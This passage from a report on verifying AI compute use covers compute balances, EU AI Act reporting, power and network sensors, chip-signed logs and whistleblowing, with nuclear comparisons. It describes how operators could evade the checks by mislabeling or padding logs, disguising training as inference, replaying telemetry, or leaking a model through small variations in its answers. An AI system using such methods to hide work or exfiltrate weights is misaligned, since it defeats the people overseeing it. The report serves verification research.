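If the total is right and declared uses account for 95 percent of the smaller cluster's work, the operator cannot have hidden a training run above the threshold. At the larger cluster, an unexplained 5 percent would be much more than enough to train Llama 3.1 405B. An auditor would have to account for more than 99 percent of that cluster's work for the year to rule out a single hidden run of 10²⁵ operations.

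None of the methods comes close to that without relying on the operator. If the auditor assumes 40 percent utilization and the chips achieve 41 percent, the estimate misses about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Even the best result from Kimpson and colleagues, 5.9 percent of peak capacity, would allow about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations to go undetected if it held for a cluster of this size.

Small physical effects matter too. Baker and colleagues mention that Meta saw its chips' output vary by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day while training Llama 3. One percent of the larger cluster's annual work is 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold.

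Being unable to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations would matter less if only much larger runs were dangerous. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, even the larger cluster's remainder could reach nearly 8 percent before it was large enough to contain a run of that size.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty, mainly secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedents, would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. As a measurement problem, compute accounting is similar to nuclear accounting in some ways and harder in others.

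Inspectors can check that chips are present much as they check numbered fuel elements, but an operator can misuse chips, like a reactor, without removing anything. The closest nuclear equivalent of a chip usage log is therefore a reactor's operating record.

As with reprocessing plants, the same percentage error matters far more at a larger cluster. Adding more meters would not help much, because random errors already largely cancel in the total. If each chip's reading had an independent random error of 10 percent, the error in the total for 100,000 chips would be only about 0.03 percent. But a wrong assumption about utilization is a systematic error, which does not average out.

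Computation, unlike uranium, is not conserved. Uranium that a plant cannot find must still be somewhere, and some may turn up later, as it did at Apollo. A chip has no opening or closing inventory of operations, so nobody can measure in December what it did in March. Used fuel also carries a record of its history in its uranium-236, and a chip has nothing as useful. The result of the work, such as a trained model, may survive, and a verifier might be able to repeat part of the calculation that produced it.

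An operator also cannot hoard computation as a government can hoard plutonium, because unused chip time cannot be stored. This offers limited protection, since a developer can save a half-trained model and continue training it later. Several small remainders could then add up to one large training run.

Some ordinary events at a data centre have no exact nuclear counterpart:

- Idle chips use up chip-hours without performing operations. If an auditor counts those hours as work, the remainder will be too large. If the auditor accepts the operator's word that chips were idle, they may have been busy with something else, although a power meter should reveal a chip that was working hard.
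- Failed runs perform real operations and may leave nothing useful behind. They resemble the process losses at a fuel plant, except that the plant has scrap for an inspector to sample, while a developer may have deleted everything from a failed run.
- Repeated work is common in large clusters. Erben and colleagues estimate that hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. After a failure, the developer may have to repeat whatever the chips had done since the last saved copy.

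An honest account would need a separate line for each of these, and the operator would have to supply most of the figures.

Even a perfect balance would cover only the chips the verifier knows about. A hidden data centre would be missing from both sides of the balance. Baker notes that nuclear inspectors who concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

### What developers and chip buyers have to report

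The EU's AI Act is one law in force in late 2026 that requires developers to report computation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is as capable as the most advanced models. Its provider, usually the developer, must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Providers must also document the computing resources and energy they used and show the documents to the Commission's AI Office on request. Some providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty, unless the model is above the threshold and classed as a systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, although providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

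The guidelines let a provider estimate training compute from chip use or from the model's design. With either method, the provider should record its assumptions, and the estimate should be accurate to within 30 percent in the provider's best judgement. A provider that estimated 8 × 10²⁴ operations could therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, slightly over the threshold, and still have met this standard. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

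That tolerance is reasonable for sorting models into broad classes but far too wide for a compute balance, since 30 percent of the larger cluster's annual work is nearly forty times the threshold. The Act does not require a balance. A provider reports on the training of a particular model and can leave out much related work, including safety tests, exploratory research and some failed experiments. It does not have to explain how it used the rest of its chips. Argentina's 1955 agreement likewise required no material balance.

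A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, set a broader reporting rule. It required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Kimpson and colleagues note, and on clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations a second, which is exactly the speed of the larger cluster in the example.

American export rules still require some buyers to account for the chips themselves. Avellar and Grunewald report that foreign data centres the US government has approved in advance as "Validated End Users" must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The ordinary record-keeping rules for exports do not require inventory logs. As of July 2026, the export regulations did not directly cover customers who rent chips through the cloud.

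Avellar and Grunewald propose audits to fill this last gap if the government limits how much computing foreign cloud companies may sell. The companies would report each customer's total operations twice a year, supported by billing and usage records. Where they could not measure utilization, they could assume a default value, which would bring back the main error in counting chip-hours. A customer could also stay under the limit by splitting its work among several companies, so Avellar and Grunewald would have the companies share information, similar to the central register of uranium sales that officials discussed in London in 1959.

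## How declared usage logs could be checked

An operator's usage log supplies most of the figures in a compute balance, so an auditor must decide how much to trust it. Baker and colleagues would require companies to declare the large clusters they own and what they ran on them. A declaration of use would include the code, the training data, checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), the finished model, records of users' prompts, and figures on how heavily the chips were used.

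Suppose the operator of the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example files this summary for March:

| Declared use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Training a language model | 40.0 million |
| Answering customers' requests | 25.0 million |
| Tests and failed runs | 6.0 million |
| Idle or under repair | 3.4 million |
| Total | 74.4 million |

The total is right, since 100,000 chips have 74.4 million chip-hours in March. But suppose the operator also secretly trained a second model using 7 million chip-hours, or about 10²⁵ operations at 40 percent of peak speed.

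If the operator had left that job out of the log, the entries would have added up to 67.4 million hours, and an auditor would have asked about the rest. A more careful operator could fill the gap by mislabeling the job and counting its 7 million hours as answering customers' requests. It could also declare 40 million hours for a training run that took 33 million. Or it could run the job on about 9,400 chips left off its declared inventory, in which case every entry for the declared chips could be true. The log adds up in all three cases, as a government's false uranium books could, so the auditor needs evidence from outside the log.

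### Running part of the work again

The most direct way to check a declared job is to rerun part of it. If the operator saved 1,000 checkpoints during the declared training run of 40 million chip-hours, each stretch between checkpoints took about 40,000 chip-hours. The auditor picks a stretch at random, loads the checkpoint at its start, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Rerunning ten stretches would take 400,000 chip-hours, or 1 percent of the run. That is about 17 days on 1,000 chips.

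Baker and colleagues suggest doing this on a "trusted cluster". The auditor would supply and run the chips, and the operator would control what information left the building. They list building such clusters as future work.

A rerun would also show how many chip-hours the work needs, so the auditor would not have to guess the utilization. If a stretch declared at 40,000 chip-hours took only 33,000 to rerun on the same kind of chip, the operator probably padded the log. The operator could try to hide the padding by submitting code that includes useless calculations it never ran. Baker and colleagues consider this harder to catch than other kinds of padding, such as declaring the same job twice.

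A successful rerun shows that the declared work would produce the declared result, but the operator may have got the result some other way, for example by joining records from separate training runs and presenting them as one. If the record is divided into 1,000 stretches and only one contains a false join, an auditor who reruns ten at random has a 1 percent chance of finding it.

Baker and colleagues describe less demanding tests that an auditor could apply to every stretch of training. The auditor could require the operator to use its training data in a random order that the operator did not choose, or test whether each checkpoint has memorised the most recent training data. Researchers have done only limited experiments with these tests. Random ordering also doesn't suit training in which the model generates its own data along the way, as in some reinforcement learning.

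Reruns may not match exactly even when the operator is honest. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. If an auditor has to tolerate small differences, a dishonest operator has some room to hide things.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that auditors may not need this tolerance for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Repeated runs on the same type of chip, with the same software and settings, agreed to the last bit, except for some models whose numbers had been compressed to integers. Cankaya traced that variation to particular pieces of software. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicted the exact results of four types of Nvidia chip, so an auditor might not need the operator's hardware. An expert told Baker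 and colleagues that emulating AI chips costs roughly 10,000 times as much as using them, so this method would be practical only for very small samples.

For an exact rerun, the operator would have to log the batch size, meaning how many requests the chip processed together. This adds only one number per step. It also makes undeclared requests harder to hide among declared ones, because a different batch size usually changes the rounding. But Cankaya found that batch size stopped affecting the results when a model processed prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, so rounding would not expose a false batch size for those prompts.

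Rerunning a logged computation resembles analysing spent fuel at a reprocessing plant, but the uranium-236 in the fuel is there regardless of how well anyone kept records. An auditor can repeat a computation only if the operator kept the code, data and checkpoints, which the operator may have deleted innocently, for example after a failed run.

### Sensors on the power supply

An auditor can rerun jobs in the log to check them, and a power sensor can reveal jobs that are missing from the log or mislabeled. The auditor would own the sensor and clamp it around a cable, so the operator's software could not change the reading.

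Gargiulo and Kulp, whose detector could recognise training from one chip's power use, also tested four ways of disguising training as inference. They recorded 680 disguised runs across 17 models. For each disguise, they tested a detector that had learned from the other three. It caught three of the four disguises at least 99 percent of the time, but it caught the hardest, which mixed small training updates with ordinary inference, only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule designed to recognise the moment when a model is updated raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent compared with ordinary full training.

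Kimpson recorded an Nvidia H200 chip doing its declared work, which was inference and idling, and had a detector flag anything that looked different. A detector that has to recognise training, by contrast, may fail against a disguise that nobody anticipated. In one day's recordings, Kimpson hid 188 usable episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among declared inference. Kimpson's detector caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

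This is a very good result for one chip running one small model. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if each chip in the 100,000-chip cluster had its own sensor and raised false alarms that often, inspectors would get about 11,000 an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips or ignore brief alarms, and a patient operator might exploit either. Kimpson compares an alarm to what the IAEA calls an anomaly, which requires investigation but doesn't prove a violation. The detector flagged undeclared work of any kind, including work that had nothing to do with AI.

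The method also depends on a good recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the alarm was on 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle, so an inspector would soon have noticed the mistake. Including training in the recordings by mistake was more dangerous because it was harder to notice. When training made up about 5 percent of the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed the best-hidden training entirely and raised no alarms on declared work. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and later test the detector with training they had hidden themselves.

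Kimpson's method resembles the AEC inspectors' comparison of fuel elements with a reference element. But U-235 gives off the same gamma rays everywhere, while the current a chip draws depends on its software and varies from day to day. In a rough check using recordings from a single day, the method flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days.

A single meter for a whole data centre would be cheaper than a sensor on every chip. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the program found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs.

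Only one of the eight disguises tested worked well. It hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the program still detected at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small-scale experiments, this disguise increased the computation needed to train a model equally well by 93 to 267 percent. However, all the power data came from a simulation, and nobody has shown that the method works at a real data centre. Other equipment with a similar rhythm of power use would also trigger false detections.

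Sensors are poor at detecting padding. When Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work could go unnoticed in a power reading, they had to assume that the declared work had taken place, because a power meter cannot confirm it. An auditor would therefore also want to rerun some of the declared work.

### Taps on the network

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. Baker and colleagues estimate that a server's connections inside a cluster carry around 100 gigabytes a second. At that rate, a tap would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so it could keep only random samples. Traffic between individual chips is about ten times faster, and tapping it would require redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the cluster. Nobody yet knows how to tell, even from good samples, whether the cluster ran only the declared code.

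*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes tapping only the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. A device would compute a hash of everything that passed through them. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a piece of data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. The auditor would receive the hashes while the operator kept the data. Later, the auditor could pick some hashes and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where someone could rerun the work behind it.

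If one record in a thousand were false, challenging 3,200 records at random would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, regardless of how much traffic there was. Optical splitters would give each side its own copy of the signals, so each could check the other's electronics without having to trust them.

The operator could still do secret work inside the building. The device is meant to stop the results from getting out, but it might not stop all of them, because an operator could hide information in small variations in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact reruns of the kind Cankaya tested would prevent much of this leakage.

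The device exists only as a design and a slow software simulation. The team thinks a demonstration would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months.

The hashes would work like the "mailbox" declarations proposed for research reactors. They would be stronger evidence in one way, because they would be tied to the data that actually passed along the cable, whereas a mailbox holds only the operator's statements. The tap is a little like a seal on a reactor lid, except that a reactor can run for months with its lid closed, while a data centre serving customers has to let data out all day.

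### Logs signed by the chip

The chips could also keep the log themselves. Baker and colleagues describe a chip that would start up only with approved basic software (secure boot). That software would record each job and sign the record with a secret key stored in the chip. The signed record, or certificate, could state that a certain model came from certain code and data. To keep an operator from secretly deleting certificates, the chip could keep a running count of them that nobody could reset. If the count reached 500 and the operator produced 499 certificates, the auditor would know that one was missing.

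*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes how to check a finished model against a signed record of its training. The auditor first confirms that the signatures come from known software, then calculates a short digest from the finished model and looks for it in the record. A match ties the model to the record, but the auditor would still need the running count, or some other check, to learn whether the chips had also trained a different model.

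Developers have released a limited form of such certificates as open-source software, but a version that covers everything a chip does is still a design. With the full version, the auditor would learn what the chip computed instead of inferring it from heat or current. The main difficulty is that the chip sits in the operator's building, and its manufacturer may come from a country that the auditor's government does not trust. Baker and colleagues expect the security features of current chips to be hackable. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in related features of its own and AMD's processors. A hardware flaw usually cannot be repaired, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

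Chips already report simpler readings, such as temperature, memory use and power draw. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used these readings to tell training from other work. Their program was right 98.2 percent of the time over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. It wrongly labelled about 3 percent of other work as training, which would lead to many false accusations in a large cluster. Its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent against the most difficult disguises.

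These results assume that the operator cannot alter the readings. Software that the operator controls currently collects them, and it could replay readings from a permitted job while a forbidden one was running. AEC staff had the same worry about reactor power meters, and the IAEA later addressed it by using its own monitors. A signed log lacks that independence because the chip being inspected also takes the measurements.

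### The supplier's ledger

None of these devices would find the 9,400 chips missing from the operator's inventory. To find them, an auditor could check the books of companies that sell or rent out chips. These records resemble the AEC's record of the uranium it shipped. The operator cannot alter a seller's invoices, and would have to explain any serial number that appears on an invoice but not in the inventory.

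A seller's records, like the American uranium database, do not show who has the goods now or what a chip has computed. Baker and colleagues suggest periodically checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from the time they leave the factory until they are destroyed. This would be easier for new chips than for existing ones, which inspectors would have to trace after the fact.

A cloud provider has more information than a seller, including a record of the chip-hours it billed. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a customer who rents chips normally controls only its own programs, not the underlying machine. The provider could therefore take readings that the customer could not alter, and a regulator could compare them with the customer's log. This does not help when an AI developer owns its data centres, because the provider and the customer are then the same company.

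### What employees know

Employees may know that a log is false even if no instrument detects it. An engineer who spent March on the second model, for example, would know that the log was wrong. Large AI projects have involved many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These counts leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centres.

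To make it safer for employees to report false declarations, Baker and colleagues suggest that an operator send all its relevant employees, one after another, to a building the auditor controls. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a visit would not identify an informer. Employees could read the declarations about their own work there and say privately whether they were true. Rewards could also encourage employees to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023.

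These programmes need no new technology, so governments could start them sooner than any of the technical checks. Their effectiveness is much harder to predict, because a government could confine a secret project to a few loyal people and watch them closely. There could also be fewer potential witnesses as AI systems take over more of the engineering, although somebody would still have to give the orders and look after the buildings.

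The FBI interviewed Apollo's former employees more than ten years after the shortage came to light. By then, many of the records that might have confirmed their accounts no longer existed. Interviews at an AI company would be more useful while the checkpoints still existed.

### Trade secrets

Companies are likely to object most to the loss of secrecy, because a complete log contains their customers' private requests and their own code, data and models, which are some of the most valuable things they own.

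The usual reply is that an auditor can test this material without removing it. A trusted cluster could release only a short answer, such as pass or fail. Some chips also support Confidential Computing, which is meant to let two parties run an agreed program on data that neither can otherwise read. The UK AI Security Institute piloted it with the AI company Anthropic and the software group OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. To protect customers, the operator could keep only a random sample of requests, delete them after a few days, or let large customers store their own.

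Baker also argues from precedent. Nearly all countries agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. This precedent is more reassuring about declaring where data centres are than about declaring what they run, because a rival who learned the location of a missile base could not use the missiles, whereas one who copied a model could use it the same day. Keeping the log confidential would therefore depend on technology that still has known weaknesses.

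### Cost

Nvidia alone was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024, so putting a sensor on every chip would require making and installing millions of sensors. Baker and colleagues note that one sensor per rack of servers would be much cheaper but less precise. They estimate that storing customers' requests for a month would cost about 0.01 percent as much as processing them, so keeping the data for reruns should not be a serious burden.

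In 2023, Baker roughly estimated that inspecting AI chips would cost no more than the nuclear inspections governments already accept. The estimate covers the inspections themselves and assumes that somebody has already developed secure and affordable ways to check what the chips did. Most of those methods are still prototypes or designs.

### Undeclared data centres

A secret data centre might be hard to detect from outside. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that a site with 10,000 H100 chips would draw about 10 megawatts, which an electricity company would notice but could not distinguish from other large customers. The owner could also generate its own power. Internet traffic would not reveal the site either, because the distinctive exchanges between chips during training stay inside the building.

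Inspectors could look for hidden sites by tracking chips, builders and suppliers instead of electricity. Tracing chips from the factory would make it harder to collect thousands of them unnoticed, and construction workers or intelligence agencies might report a hidden site. Nuclear inspectors took a similar approach after Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections. According to Baker, that failure led governments to greatly strengthen the inspection system, and the strongest version has had no known major failures.

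That record may be hard to repeat with chips, because a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant is a specialised factory, while a secret data centre can look like an ordinary warehouse. The data centre may not need to be large either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that progress in distributed training, which spreads one training run over many sites, could make small clusters useful for large runs. An agreement that exempted small clusters from reporting could then leave a serious gap.

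### Rules that total computation does not capture

A government may care more about what a model can do than about how much computing a company did to train it. One training run of 10²⁵ operations could produce a harmless translation program, and another of the same size could produce a model that helps people build biological weapons, but both would count the same in a compute balance.

Baker and colleagues accept that a limit on computation may be a poor proxy for the real concern, but they argue that a checked log also identifies the model and its data, so the auditor can test that model for dangerous abilities. This works only if the tests are good, and deciding what to test for is a separate problem from checking the log. Some rules would not need a log. If an agreement limited only how many chips a country could own, inspectors would have to count chips and look for hidden ones, but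 would not need to know what the chips had computed.

Any fixed limit would also become less useful over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. An amount of hidden computation too small to matter one year could be enough to train a dangerous model a few years later. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification could prevent violations indefinitely. They see its purpose as overseeing the most advanced models long enough for other countries to understand them and prepare defences.
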